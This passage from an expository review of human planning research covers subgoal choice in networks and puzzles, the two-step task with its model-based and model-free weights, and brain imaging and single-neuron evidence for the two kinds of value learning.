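Solway and colleagues define the best division of a problem as the one that minimises the average number of trial-and-error attempts needed to find the best solutions to a set of tasks. This division also gives the shortest description of those solutions, because many of them can reuse the same routine. For the Tower of Hanoi, the best division has three regions, one for each position of the largest disc.

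To see whether people find such divisions, the researchers taught 40 people which places in an imaginary town were next to each other, without showing them a map. The participants then chose a location for a bus stop that they could travel to from anywhere while making deliveries. Every place had three neighbours, but two places formed a *bottleneck* between the two halves of the town. After an adjustment for chance, people chose these two 4.4 times as often as the others.

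The question about a bus stop may have prompted people to look for a central place. In two further experiments without a bus stop, people planning a route tended to name the bottleneck first, and they judged whether it lay on the shortest route more quickly than they judged other places. In a final experiment, 35 people solved Tower of Hanoi problems, some of which had two equally short solutions, one moving the largest disc once and the other moving it twice. Seventeen people usually moved it once and seven usually moved it twice, as one would expect if crossing between regions takes extra planning.

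These findings show that people use a problem's structure, but they are also consistent with explanations other than Solway's. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* reproduces the preference for bottlenecks with a different model, in which people infer clusters of connected places. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, point out that most theories make the same predictions for towns with such an obvious bottleneck.

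Their own theory is that people choose subgoals that reduce the planning they have to do without making the route much longer. Suppose the direct way from work to the post office is 12 blocks, and finding it takes 6 units of mental search. Going by a familiar café makes the walk 13 blocks, but planning it takes only 2 units. Adding blocks and units gives 18 for the direct route and 15 for the route by the café, so the café is a good subgoal. The best set of subgoals is the one with the lowest average total over all the journeys a person might have to make.

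The best subgoals therefore depend on how the person searches. A subgoal halfway along can save a lot of work for a planner who systematically looks further and further ahead. The same subgoal slows down a planner who searches at random, because a random walk will often reach the goal without passing through the subgoal.

Correa and colleagues tested the theory with 806 people and 30 eight-place networks, picked at random from a much larger set. After practising journeys in one network, each person said which places they would use as subgoals. The researchers compared theories that each define the best subgoals by the purpose they serve. The most successful theory assumed that people choose subgoals that minimise the computation needed for a search resembling de Groot's progressive deepening.

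A simpler rule, based on *betweenness centrality*, did better still. Betweenness centrality measures how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places. In a line of five places, the middle one is on the route between four pairs of other places, its neighbours are each on the route between three, and the end places are on none. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use this measure as a shortcut, since it usually favours the same places as the theory of planning costs.

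It is a strange shortcut, though, because calculating it exactly requires finding the shortest routes between all the places. The number of times people had visited each place predicted their answers less well, which is evidence against the idea that they just remember the places they passed through most often. *Learning to Decompose* reports that neural networks develop human-like preferences for subgoals when they learn to find routes, so an explicit calculation may not be necessary.

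The evidence also depends heavily on people's own reports of their subgoals. When a journey had several equally short routes, the one people had taken passed through the subgoal they later named 75.4% of the time. A random choice among those routes would have done so 70.5% of the time. The instructions had also suggested that setting subgoals might help. The study is therefore better evidence about which subgoals people prefer than about how often they use subgoals at all.

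### Short descriptions or short routes?

In Solway's experiments, the solution that was easiest to describe was also one of the shortest. Sanborn and colleagues separated ease of description from length with Lightbot, a game in which players program a robot to switch on all the lights in a small world of blocks. The robot can walk, jump, turn left, turn right and switch on a light. Some players could also store a sequence of instructions as a routine and reuse it.

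In one puzzle, the shortest solution takes the robot 46 actions. Players could store four routines, which let them write this solution in 29 instructions. Another program has only 22 instructions but makes the robot take 87 actions. Which one a player should prefer depends on whether they want the robot to finish quickly or the program to be simple.

The researchers analysed data from 164 people with no programming experience. Two of the four groups could store routines and two could not. In each pair, one group had instructions and bonuses that rewarded short solutions, while the other received a fixed bonus for each completed puzzle. People who could store routines wrote shorter programs than those who could not, but their robots took more actions. This was true even with the fixed bonus, so the difference was not just a response to being paid for short programs.

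However, players had to drag each instruction into place, while the robot's extra actions took no effort from them, so they may simply have been saving themselves work. The group that had no routines and no reason to be brief is more informative. In two of the three puzzles designed for this comparison, this group wrote more repetitive solutions than people who were paid to use few actions, although repetitive solutions took longer to write out. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that repetition makes a solution easier to keep in mind while planning. The preference has limits, since 55% of this group's solutions across all six puzzles were as short as possible.

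The longer, more repetitive solutions may be a sensible compromise between the length of the route and the difficulty of thinking about it, but a model that assigns −1 to every action would treat them as mistakes.

### What this means for Markov decision processes

Kuperwajs and colleagues write that most earlier studies of planning assume complete and fixed task representations. If people construct their own representations, a researcher who lists the task's states may be describing a space that those people never searched.

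Suppose someone in the maze with two corridors overlooks obstacle A and goes left. Left is the shortest way in the maze as that person represents it, so the planning may have been perfect. But a researcher who uses the full maze as the Markov decision process will see a poor choice, and may blame shallow search or random error.

A correct choice can be just as misleading about how a person planned. Someone who considers only A takes the same 14 steps as someone who considers every obstacle. The full model predicts both routes perfectly but describes only the second person's planning.

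Researchers can make almost any route look optimal if they are free to choose either the representation or the penalty for planning. They therefore need evidence about the representation other than the route itself, such as Ho's memory tests or recordings of people thinking aloud.

Even the newer theories begin with the researcher's description of the task. Ho's planner can leave out obstacles, but the states, actions and rewards stay the same. The subgoals in the studies by Solway and Correa come from a network the researchers drew. These models can explain how someone simplifies a description, but not how a solver first thinks of counting the players left in a tournament or drawing a line outside the dots.

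Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, try to derive the states from the goal. In their theory, experiences belong to the same state if they serve the person's or animal's goal equally well. A hungry person might divide the objects in a room by whether they are edible, and a cold person by whether they give off heat.

Amir and colleagues illustrated the theory with rats choosing between two sources of sugar water, and found that the goals that best fitted the rats' choices favoured larger amounts and shorter delays. This shows what the rats preferred, but does not test whether they grouped their experiences as the theory proposes. Amir and colleagues also acknowledge that they still have to assume a fixed set of observations and actions. For the nine-dot problem, the researcher would have to decide whether drawing outside the square was one of those actions.

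## Do people's choices show that they plan with a model?

Researchers can tell a planner from a model-free learner only when the two make different choices. A newly blocked road separates them only once, because the model-free commuter also starts learning to avoid it after the first bad morning. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that produces such cases repeatedly. This *two-step task* and its variants have provided much of the behavioural evidence that people combine planning with model-free learning.

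### The task on the screen

Each trial starts with the same two Tibetan characters, which mean nothing to the participant. The participant has two seconds to choose one. The chosen character moves to the top of the screen, and a new pair appears on a coloured background, such as pink or blue. The participant chooses one of these and sees either a pound coin or a zero.

One of the first two characters, A, leads to the pink pair 70% of the time and to the blue pair 30% of the time. The other, B, does the reverse. These probabilities never change. Each of the four characters in the second step has its own probability of paying a coin, which drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning which character is most likely to pay.

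The 17 participants practised on 50 trials with different pictures and then completed 201 trials in a brain scanner. The researchers had told them that the payoffs would change and that each first character led mainly to one of the two pairs, but not which pair.

Trials on which a rare transition leads to a coin are the most informative. Suppose a participant chooses A, unexpectedly gets the blue pair, and wins a coin. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A was followed by a coin. A planner learns that the blue pair is worth more than it seemed and becomes more likely to choose B, which usually leads to that pair.

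### One trial in numbers

Suppose the participant expects the better character in each pair to pay half the time, giving it a value of 0.5, and the other character has a value of 0.3. The participant chooses A, gets the blue pair, picks the better blue character and wins a coin. If the participant corrects values by a fifth of the error, that character's value rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the value of the better pink character stays at 0.5.

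Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, set out the standard equations. With the pairs named by colour, the planner's value for A is

Q_MB(A) = P(pink | A) · V(pink) + P(blue | A) · V(blue)

Here P(pink | A) is the probability that A leads to the pink pair, and V(pink) is the value of the better pink character. This is the Bellman equation with no reward at the first step and no discounting. After the winning trial, the planner's two values are

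- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The planner now prefers B. A model-free learner who credits the coin directly to the first choice raises A's value from 0.5 to 0.6, leaves B's at 0.5 and chooses A again. The two learners differ only in the first choice of each trial. No planning remains after the second choice, so both learn how often each character pays.

Daw and colleagues also allowed for people who do some of both. In their mixture model, the value that guides the first choice is

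Q(A) = w · Q_MB(A) + (1 − w) · Q_MF(A)

where Q_MF is the model-free value and w, the *model-based weight*, runs from 0 for a pure model-free learner to 1 for a pure planner. With w = 0.39, A is worth about 0.57 after the winning trial and B about 0.53, so this person tends to repeat A. The person would prefer B only if w were above 0.71, because the coin moved the model-free values much further apart than the planner's values.

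Planning therefore shows up in how often people repeat a choice, and a single trial reveals very little. The model turns the difference between the two values into a probability:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [Q(A) − Q(B)]))

A higher β means the person chooses the better option more consistently. The table uses β = 5, close to the median in the experiment, and the same starting values each time.

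| What happened after choosing A | Planner repeats A | Model-free learner repeats A | Mixture with w = 0.39 repeats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, coin | 55% | 62% | 59% |
| Rare transition, coin | 45% | 62% | 56% |
| Common transition, no coin | 45% | 38% | 41% |
| Rare transition, no coin | 55% | 38% | 44% |

The model-free learner is more likely to repeat A after a coin, whichever transition occurred. The planner is also more likely to repeat A if the coin followed a common transition, but less likely if it followed a rare one. The mixture repeats A more often after a coin, but the coin makes less difference when the transition was rare.

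### What people chose

The participants' choices looked like the mixture. As a group, they repeated the first choice more often after a coin, which rules out pure planning of the kind in the equation. The size of this effect depended on the transition, so simple model-free learning can't explain the choices either.

Individuals varied widely. The coin had a clear effect in 14 of the 17 people, its combination with the transition had a clear effect in 10, and seven people showed both effects. The median model-based weight was 0.39, and the middle half of the participants had weights between 0.29 and 0.59. Daw and colleagues estimated that the full mixture accounted for 48% of people and the purely model-free learner for 18%, with the rest divided among simpler versions.

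In the model, a person blends the two values in the same proportion on every trial, so a weight of 0.39 does not mean that someone planned on 39% of the trials. Someone who planned on some trials and not on others could still end up with a similar weight. The weight also depends on which two kinds of learner the researchers chose to mix.

### Can a habit look like a plan?

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that a learner with no model can produce the planner's pattern if it distinguishes more states. The model-free learner above treats the start of every trial as the same state. Akam and colleagues simulated one that treats it as a different state depending on the last trial's colour and outcome. This learner can learn from experience to choose A after winning with pink and B after winning with blue. If it chooses A, reaches blue by a rare transition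 and wins a coin, it switches to B as the planner does, but it has only learned which choice tends to win after each colour and outcome. It is like the driver who has learned to turn right after hearing about a bridge closure on the radio.

A second simulated learner kept a running estimate of which colour was currently better and had a fixed response to each. Its choices were also very similar to a planner's.

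Akam and colleagues were mainly concerned with animals, which train on such tasks for a long time and so have ample opportunity to discover these regularities. People in a typical experiment are unlikely to learn the rules this way, because they have only a few hundred trials and the cues predict payoffs only weakly. But they could work out such a rule once from the instructions and then follow it without thinking ahead. Akam and colleagues suggest that learners that follow such rules may help explain how planning in the task seems to become automatic with practice.

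The analysis can also make even the simplest model-free learner appear to take account of transitions. This happens in a shortened version of the task that Akam and colleagues studied, where one colour is rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20% for a block of trials, and then they swap. When the learner wins after a common transition, it has usually chosen the right first character, which it already strongly prefers. When it wins after a rare transition, it has usually chosen the wrong one and been lucky, so its preference is weaker. It therefore repeats its choice more often after a win that followed a common transition, although the transition had no effect on what it learned.

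Researchers can correct for this by including in the analysis whether each choice was the right one at the time. But Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, also found that small changes to the design can make purely model-free learners produce the planner's pattern. The table of predictions above therefore applies to the original task but may not hold for other two-step tasks, so anyone who changes the task has to simulate both learners again.

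### Can a plan look like a habit?

The standard analysis can also mistake planning for model-free learning. In *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2019) argue that this happens because many people plan with a wrong model of the task and make mistakes that look model-free.

Suppose a participant believes that the first character both determines which pair appears and directly affects the chance of a coin. After winning with A, this person works out the same values as before, 0.53 for A and 0.57 for B, but adds 0.05 to A because it seems lucky. That raises A to 0.58, so the person repeats it. Every step is planning, but the analysis would treat the choice as a sign of model-free learning.

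Feher da Silva and Hare came to this idea by accident. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they recall that participants in one of their experiments seemed to respond negatively to reward, which neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They suspected confusion, so they replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities with a story in which each event had a physical cause. They expected this to reduce the confusion, but it also removed all evidence of model-free learning. Their simulations then confirmed that planners with incorrect models can look as if they mix the two kinds of learning, and they found signs that many participants do misunderstand the task.

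The effect of the story has been less dependable than the simulation results. Another group repeated the experiment with 59 people and the same instructions and again found a mixture, even after excluding everyone who had answered a question about the task incorrectly. Misunderstanding can therefore produce the pattern, but it probably does not account for all of it. However, a short questionnaire can't rule out every odd belief, and someone may understand the rules and still forget which character leads where.

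Instructions also matter because people rarely discover the task's structure for themselves. Castro Rodrigues et al. (2022) gave people a version of the task without first explaining how it worked. According to Neuroscience News' *How Good Are We at Finding Optimal Solutions to Complex Problems?*, only a small minority of the 200 participants developed a model-based strategy, even after long experience. The researchers then explained the task to some of them, which made their choices much more model-based. Most two-step experiments begin with such an explanation, so they show whether people use a model that the experimenters have largely given them, but are poor evidence that people build one unaided.

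Another rival explanation is that people plan, but choose whole sequences of actions rather than single steps. A participant might treat "choose A, then the left-hand blue character" as one action and repeat all of it after a win, much as a model-free learner would repeat A. In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) ran two experiments in which this kind of planning and model-free learning predict different choices, and found evidence of model-free learning that action sequences could not explain. This supports a model-free component, but does not show how much of the 61% in the original experiment was due to it.

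### Does planning pay?

A resource-rational person would have little reason to plan in the original two-step task, because planning earns almost no extra reward. Akam and colleagues simulated a planner and a simple model-free learner, each with the best settings for the task. The planner won a coin on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%. A learner that chose the first character at random and learned only about the second did about as well.

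In the earlier example, the best blue character is worth 0.6 and the best pink one 0.5, so choosing B instead of A gains only 0.57 − 0.53 = 0.04 coins. Someone who made the right first choice on all 201 trials would win about four coins more than someone who chose at random. Participants received 20% of their winnings, so perfect planning would have earned them about 80 pence more.

Kool and colleagues traced the problem to five features of the task:

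1. The payoff probabilities stay between 25% and 75%, so the options are often nearly equal.
2. The payoffs change slowly, which gives a model-free learner time to catch up.
3. Even the right first choice leads to the wrong pair 30% of the time.
4. Each pair has two characters, so both pairs usually contain a reasonably good one.
5. A single coin or zero says little about how often a character pays.

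In simulations, changing any one of these made little difference, but changing all five strengthened the link between planning and reward by a factor of about 230.

The resulting task has two pairs of spaceships, and one pair appears at random on each trial. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one. Each planet has a single alien, who gives a number of points that drifts between −4 and 5. The task has no rare transitions, so the researchers look at what people do when the other pair of ships appears. If a ship from the first pair has just earned five points on the red planet, a planner will choose the second pair's ship to the red planet, whereas a model-free learner has learned only about the ship that made the trip.

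Kool and colleagues recruited 406 people online and gave each either the new task or the original, with spaceships in place of characters. The median model-based weight was 0.27 in the original task and 0.48 in the new one. In the new task, people with higher weights earned more (a correlation of 0.55), and the fitted line rose from 0.58 points a trial for a pure model-free learner to 1.25 for a pure planner. In the original task, both kinds of learner would have earned practically the same.

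These results suggest that people plan more when planning is worthwhile, but Kool and colleagues acknowledge two other possible explanations. The new task has deterministic transitions, which are easier to think about, and it has losses, which may make people more careful. The two weights are also hard to compare, because one depends on how people respond to rare transitions and the other on whether they transfer what they have learned from one pair of ships to another. In the original task, a purely model-free learner also fit the data better than the mixture on one of the two standard measures.

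Another open question is why people planned at all in the original task. Kool and colleagues suggest that people may expect planning to help because it usually does in ordinary life, or that long training on the transitions makes them think they are supposed to use that knowledge. In either case, their planning was not a response to the reward it earned them in the task.

### Is the weight a fact about the person?

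Researchers have related model-based weights to age, memory and psychiatric symptoms, which makes sense only if the weight measures something reasonably stable about each person. The signal is weak, which is a reason to doubt that it does. In the worked example, the transition changed the mixed learner's chance of repeating a choice by only three percentage points, a difference that is hard to estimate from 201 choices.

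Kool and colleagues checked their method on 200 simulated participants whose true weights they knew. In the new task, the estimated weights correlated at 0.68 with the true ones, so the true weights accounted for a little under half of the variation in the estimates. That is accurate enough to compare large groups, but not to say much about one person.

Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*, tested how stable people's scores were, both within a session and over time. Scores based on choices alone were not very stable, but stability improved when the researchers used more trials and included reaction times. Reaction times help because someone who uses a model expects the common pair and is likely to hesitate when the other pair appears. A low correlation between the weight and some other trait may therefore mean only that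 the experiment measured the weight badly.

### When do people rely on a model more?

If people can use either method, some process has to determine how much weight each one gets. Researchers call this process *arbitration*. Kool and colleagues note that most early experiments had reduced planning, for example by giving people a second task or putting them under stress, and hardly any had increased it. They think this is because the original task gave people no reason to plan more. In later experiments, people did plan more when researchers multiplied the rewards at stake.

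In those experiments, people knew about the higher stakes. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, asked whether people would also adapt to a difference that nobody mentioned. Their 140 participants played a version of the spaceship task in two phases of 125 trials. In the first phase, the pair of ships stayed the same from one trial to the next 80% of the time for one group, and switched to the other pair 80% of the time for the other group. Repeating a successful choice is good enough when the same pair keeps returning, but when the pairs keep alternating, it helps to know that ships from different pairs fly to the same planet. In the second phase, both groups saw equal numbers of repetitions and alternations.

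In that second phase, the average weight was 0.79 in the group that had seen frequent alternations and 0.67 in the other. Since both groups were doing the same task, the difference must have come from what they had learned before. It was modest compared with the variation between individuals, and it appeared only in the fitted weights. When Held and colleagues looked directly at how often people returned to a planet after a good or bad result, they found no reliable difference between the groups. The fitted model may be more sensitive because it uses the whole history of rewards, but the conclusion still depends on the model being right.

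In *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments*, Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool (2026) tested planning in a situation more like everyday choices about when to move on. Participants spent 30 minutes collecting coins from treasure chests on three islands. Each harvest from a chest yielded about 12% less than the one before, and the chest refilled after the participant left. To leave, participants chose one of two boats. Each boat sailed to its usual island 80% of the time and drifted to the third island otherwise. The trip took ten seconds and a harvest took three, so leaving too often wasted time.

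The boats work like the first characters in the two-step task, and the choices of the 127 people in the analysis again looked like a mixture of planning and model-free learning, with an average weight of 0.52. A good result on an island made people more likely to try to return there if they had reached it by the usual route. After a rare transition, a good result had no effect on average, as one would expect if planning and model-free learning lead to opposite choices. This is further evidence that misunderstanding is not the whole explanation, because the boats came with a story about rough seas and people had to choose the correct boat ten times in a row before they could start.

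People may not need a model to decide when to leave an island. Under the marginal value theorem, a classic rule from the study of animal foraging, a forager should leave when the next harvest is likely to yield less than the average rate so far. Following this rule requires only a running average. People did respond to the average, but they also left sooner when the other two islands had recently been rich. This tendency was stronger in people whose boat choices were more model-based, and Zalabak and colleagues found the same in a second group. Among people with weights below 0.5, the simple rule described their departures better than a rule that included the other islands.

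The weight estimated from one kind of decision therefore helped to predict another, which is some evidence that it measures more than noise. But it may not measure only planning, because both decisions require people to remember what each island was last worth. Someone who had a good memory or paid more attention would probably look more model-based in both.

### How much searching does a two-step task require?

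The original task has only eight possible sequences (two first choices, two pairs that each choice can lead to, and two characters in each pair), far fewer than the Tower of Hanoi or 4-in-a-row. People don't need to prune branches, limit the depth of their search or decide when to stop searching with so few sequences, so the task cannot show whether they do these things. It also cannot show whether someone with a high model-based weight would plan well in a larger problem.

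In fact, a participant can match the planner without going through the eight sequences at all. Subtracting the planner's value for B from its value for A gives

Q_MB(A) − Q_MB(B) = 0.4 × [V(pink) − V(blue)]

The planner prefers A whenever the pink pair is better and B whenever the blue pair is better, and the strength of the preference depends only on the difference between the pairs. Someone who remembers that blue is good at the moment and that B usually leads to blue will make the same choices. This person uses knowledge of what leads to what, so the choice is model-based, but it involves hardly any search. Newell and Simon's solver has a much more demanding task, because it has to generate paths and give up on some of them.

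The task is also a poor test of whether people look for the best option. A satisficer who accepts any pair that pays more than half the time would stay with A while pink was good enough, even if blue had become better. Daw and colleagues found that people tended to repeat their first choice whatever had happened on the last trial. They modelled this as a simple habit of repetition, but satisficing could contribute to it, and the usual analysis does not separate the two.

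The choices also don't show when people do their thinking. A participant who wins a coin after a rare transition could raise the stored value of B while the coin is still on the screen, then pick the character with the higher stored value on the next trial. Daw and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a planner trains a model-free learner that can later follow the planner's recommendations without further planning. Held and colleagues likewise point out that their participants may have generalised from one pair of ships to the other without planning forward. A successor representation, which is a stored prediction of the states that usually follow each choice, would also produce the same choices as planning here, because the transitions never change. A person using any of these methods would choose B on the next trial, as a planner would, but without looking ahead at the moment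 of choice.

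## Do value signals in the brain come from a model?

Two people can choose the same option after working out its value in different ways. The values they compute before choosing may differ, and researchers have looked for signals of those values in the brain, mostly with functional MRI.

### Matching a computed number to a scan

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons by several seconds. A typical scan divides the brain into blocks about 3 mm across, each with a very large number of neurons, and takes a new picture every two or three seconds.

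Researchers use a model to infer value signals, because the scanner doesn't measure value directly. They first fit a learning model to a person's choices, then run it through everything that person saw and did. This gives a number for each event, such as the size of a reward prediction error. From these numbers, they calculate how the blood signal should rise and fall in a region that tracks them, and they test each small block of the brain for a match. Some of the many blocks will match by chance, so researchers require stronger evidence when they search the whole brain.

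A match means that brain activity varies with the number a model computes. The activity may equally reflect anything else that varies in the same way, and rival models often produce very similar numbers.

### Learning what leads to what

A planner has to learn which states follow which actions, and reward is of no use for that. What helps is a *state prediction error*, a measure of how surprising the new state is:

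state prediction error = 1 − T(s, a, s′)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the learner's current estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. Suppose the learner thinks a button leads to each of two pictures with probability 0.5. If the first picture appears, the error is 0.5. If the learner then corrects the estimate by a fifth of the error, the first picture's probability rises to 0.6 and the second's falls to 0.4. If the second picture appears next time, the error is 0.6.

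In *States versus Rewards* (2010), Gläscher, Daw and colleagues looked for this error in 18 people. Participants pressed a left or right button at each of two steps, moving through a small tree of abstract pictures in which each press had a likely and an unlikely result. In the first 80 trials, the computer told them which button to press, and they earned nothing. A model-free learner learns nothing from such trials, because its reward prediction error is always zero. During a break, participants found out that the three final pictures were worth 0, 10 and 25 cents. They then made their own choices for 80 trials.

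On the first free choice, 13 of the 18 people pressed the better button. That is barely more than chance could easily produce, but later choices also showed the influence of the first session. When the researchers shuffled the order of the unrewarded trials and refitted their model, 99.6% of the shuffled orders explained people's choices less well than the true order did.

In the scans, state prediction errors correlated with activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the frontal lobe, and around the intraparietal sulcus, a groove further back. Reward prediction errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain with a rich supply of the chemical messenger dopamine. The state error signal was detectable even in the first session, when there was no reward. People with a stronger signal in the right parietal area during that session also made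 more correct choices at the start of the next one (a correlation of 0.57). The prefrontal signal was not reliably related to choice in this way.

Attention could produce the same activity, because an unexpected picture also attracts attention. Gläscher and colleagues reasoned that an unexpected payment, or the lack of an expected one, should attract at least as much attention. In the parietal area, state errors explained the activity better than the absolute size of the reward errors did. The prefrontal result was weaker, and the researchers accept that their design cannot rule out attention altogether. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning*, a study of 28 people, later reported state errors in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the insula, and reward errors in the ventral striatum.

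These are good reasons to think that the brain learns what leads to what separately from learning about reward. But a state prediction error updates a model, and a person can update a model without using it. In the best-fitting account of the free choices, the weight on planning started at about 0.6 and fell to about 0.25 by the tenth trial, although participants presumably still knew the tree. As Daw points out, learning the model is the easy part of model-based learning, and the harder question is how the brain uses the model to compute values.

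### Values in a maze that keeps changing

Dylan Simon and Nathaniel Daw looked for the values themselves. In their task, described in *Solving the detour problem in navigation*, people moved through a virtual four-by-four grid of locations to reach four rewarded goals. One-way doors connected the locations, and each door had a 1 in 24 chance of reversing at each move. If each of the grid's 24 pairs of neighbouring locations shared one door, an average of one door reversed per move.

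A model-free learner does badly here, because the value it has stored for a door may depend on a route that no longer exists. According to *Neural correlates of forward planning in a spatial decision task in humans* (2011), the model-based account explained people's choices and the value signals in the striatum better than a model-free one. Activity in the medial temporal lobe and the frontal cortex also correlated with quantities used to compute model-based value.

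The striatal result was unexpected, since most earlier work had linked the striatum to model-free learning. The maze is a harder test of planning than the two-step task, because a stored summary of where each choice leads soon goes out of date.

### Is the signal in the ventral striatum a mixture?

Daw and colleagues scanned their 17 participants during the two-step task to find out whether prediction errors in the ventral striatum come from model-free or model-based learning. The usual view was that a separate model-free system produces these errors. If so, striatal activity should not reflect the difference between common and rare transitions, even in people whose choices do.

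The researchers had to distinguish model-free values from planned ones, which differ in the previous section's worked example. After winning a coin through a rare transition, the participant values A at 0.6 by the model-free method and at 0.53 by planning. The better pink character is worth 0.5 and the better blue one 0.6. Suppose the participant now chooses A again.

| Event | Model-free error | Planner's error |
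|---|---|---|
| The pink pair appears | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.10 | 0.5 − 0.53 = −0.03 |
| The blue pair appears | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | 0.6 − 0.53 = +0.07 |
| The better pink character pays a coin | 1 − 0.5 = +0.50 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.50 |
| The better pink character pays nothing | 0 − 0.5 = −0.50 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.50 |

The two errors differ only slightly when the second pair appears, and they are the same when the outcome appears. The researchers therefore included both the model-free errors and the difference between the planner's errors and the model-free errors in the analysis. If the striatum carried only model-free errors, the difference would explain nothing further.

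It did explain more on both sides of the ventral striatum. The medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, gave a similar but weaker result. People whose choices were more model-based also had a more model-based signal in the right ventral striatum, and behaviour accounted for 28% of the variation in the signal. Daw and colleagues concluded that the striatum carries a mixture of the two kinds of value, in proportions that match each person's choices.

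The analysis gives stronger evidence against a purely model-free signal than for a mixture. A region that carried only the planner's errors would also match both series, because the planner's error is the model-free error plus the difference between the two.

A second analysis looked at activity at the start of each trial on which a person repeated the previous choice. Activity was higher if that choice had just earned a coin, which Daw and colleagues took as a sign of model-free learning. But a coin also makes A more valuable to a planner. In the example, A is worth 0.57 to the planner after a common transition with a coin and 0.43 without one, and 0.53 and 0.47 after a rare transition. The planner differs from a model-free learner in that the coin makes more difference after a common transition, and the researchers found no reliable effect of that kind across the group. The case for a mixture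 therefore depends heavily on the correlation between brain and behaviour, which was measured in only 17 people.

The finding is also theoretically puzzling, because a planner does not need reward prediction errors to compute long-run values. Daw and colleagues suggested that the planner's prediction errors might train a model-free system. They also warned that the blood-oxygen signal in the striatum reflects cortical input and local activity as well as dopamine, so the model-free and model-based parts of the signal could come from different sources within the striatum.

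### The challenge to model-free errors

In 2023, Feher da Silva and colleagues argued that the earlier reports of a mixture in the ventral striatum came from flawed analyses and were probably spurious. Using analyses they considered more appropriate, they found no evidence of model-free prediction errors there. This contradicts the usual view that the ventral striatum is the one place where model-free learning is beyond doubt.

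Much of the older evidence doesn't settle the question. Many studies, including those by Gläscher and the depression researchers, found that the ventral striatum follows errors computed from a model-free learner, but a planner's errors can be the same at the moment of payment, as the table shows. Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning*, used high-resolution scans to separate reward prediction errors for states from those for actions. Each kind is characteristic of a different model-free algorithm, so the study did not compare learning with and without a model.

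Feher da Silva and colleagues also measured mental effort, and found that instructions that led to more correct model-based behaviour reduced it. Researchers commonly assume that model-free learning runs all the time with little effort, and that people add planning when the extra reward justifies the extra effort, so they would expect people who plan more to work harder. Feher da Silva and colleagues concluded that model-free learning may not be automatic, and that people can save effort by relying on a model alone instead of weighing two strategies against each other.

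The result on effort is a problem for theories in which people plan only when the benefit justifies the effort, at least as accounts of this task. It is less of a problem for the idea that planning generally takes effort, because the two-step task requires hardly any search. Someone who understands the task has little left to work out, while someone who is confused may try one idea about how it works after another.

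*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* is in effect a reply to the claim that model-free learning may not be automatic. It reanalyses choices from the 2023 study, in which the instructions clearly stated that an option's position on the screen had nothing to do with reward and used a story to explain why. Participants were still more likely to choose the same position again after a reward than after no reward. This looks like simple reinforcement of whatever came before the reward.

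The reanalysis makes it hard to maintain that people learn only through a correct model. It does not restore the evidence for model-free errors in the ventral striatum, because it covers choices and not scans. The argument of *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* also still partly applies, since a participant who privately suspects that the left side is lucky would behave in the same way. The safest reading for now is that some crude learning from reward influences people's choices, and that activity in the ventral striatum is poor evidence for where this learning happens.

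### Recordings from single neurons

Electrodes can record from individual neurons, which avoids the mixing of sources in the blood signal. Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, recorded from 661 neurons in two rhesus macaques that played a version of the two-step task for juice. The neurons were in four regions: the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobe), the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the caudate and the putamen (both parts of the striatum).

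Each final option kept the same payoff for five to nine trials before it could change. In simulations of this version of the task, a planner earned 1.30 units per trial, slightly more than the 1.24 earned by a model-free learner, and random choice earned 1.00. The monkeys' choices reflected both planning and model-free learning, but planning had the stronger influence.

The researchers computed the value of each first option by both methods and tested which neurons followed each value. In the anterior cingulate, 30% of neurons followed the model-based value but not the model-free one, compared with 19% to 24% in the other regions. About 10% would pass this test by chance. Another 18% of anterior cingulate neurons followed both values, compared with 4% to 8% elsewhere. As a group, the anterior cingulate and caudate neurons carried the model-based value more than half a second before the options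 appeared. The monkeys could anticipate the choice because they always started with the same two options.

After a common transition, the caudate neurons responded more positively to the value of the option the monkey had chosen than to that of the other option. After a rare transition, this pattern reversed within about 200 milliseconds, so the activity followed the value of the option that usually leads to the place where the monkey had just arrived. A learner that didn't know the transition structure could not identify that option.

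Neurons in both parts of the striatum also fired more for a high reward and less if the previous reward had been high, as expected of a reward prediction error. Miranda and colleagues describe this as a sign of model-free learning, but they note that planning and model-free learning use the same error at the moment of feedback. The single-neuron data therefore have the same ambiguity as the scans.

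The monkeys had also practised extensively before the recordings began. Miranda and colleagues accept that some of the apparently model-based signals could therefore come from the sophisticated habits that Akam and colleagues described.

### What happens when researchers interfere

All these results are correlations. A region's activity could track model-based value without contributing to the choice, and one reviewer of Miranda and colleagues' paper made this criticism of the recordings. To find out whether a region contributes, researchers have to change its activity or study people with damage to it.

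Much of the older evidence comes from rats. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for cheese, then test it when it is not hungry. It should stop pressing if it was doing so to get the cheese, but carry on if it was pressing from habit. Daw and colleagues cite studies in which damage to the brain areas for one kind of control left the other working fairly independently. These findings support the idea of two partly separate systems, at least for one-step plans.

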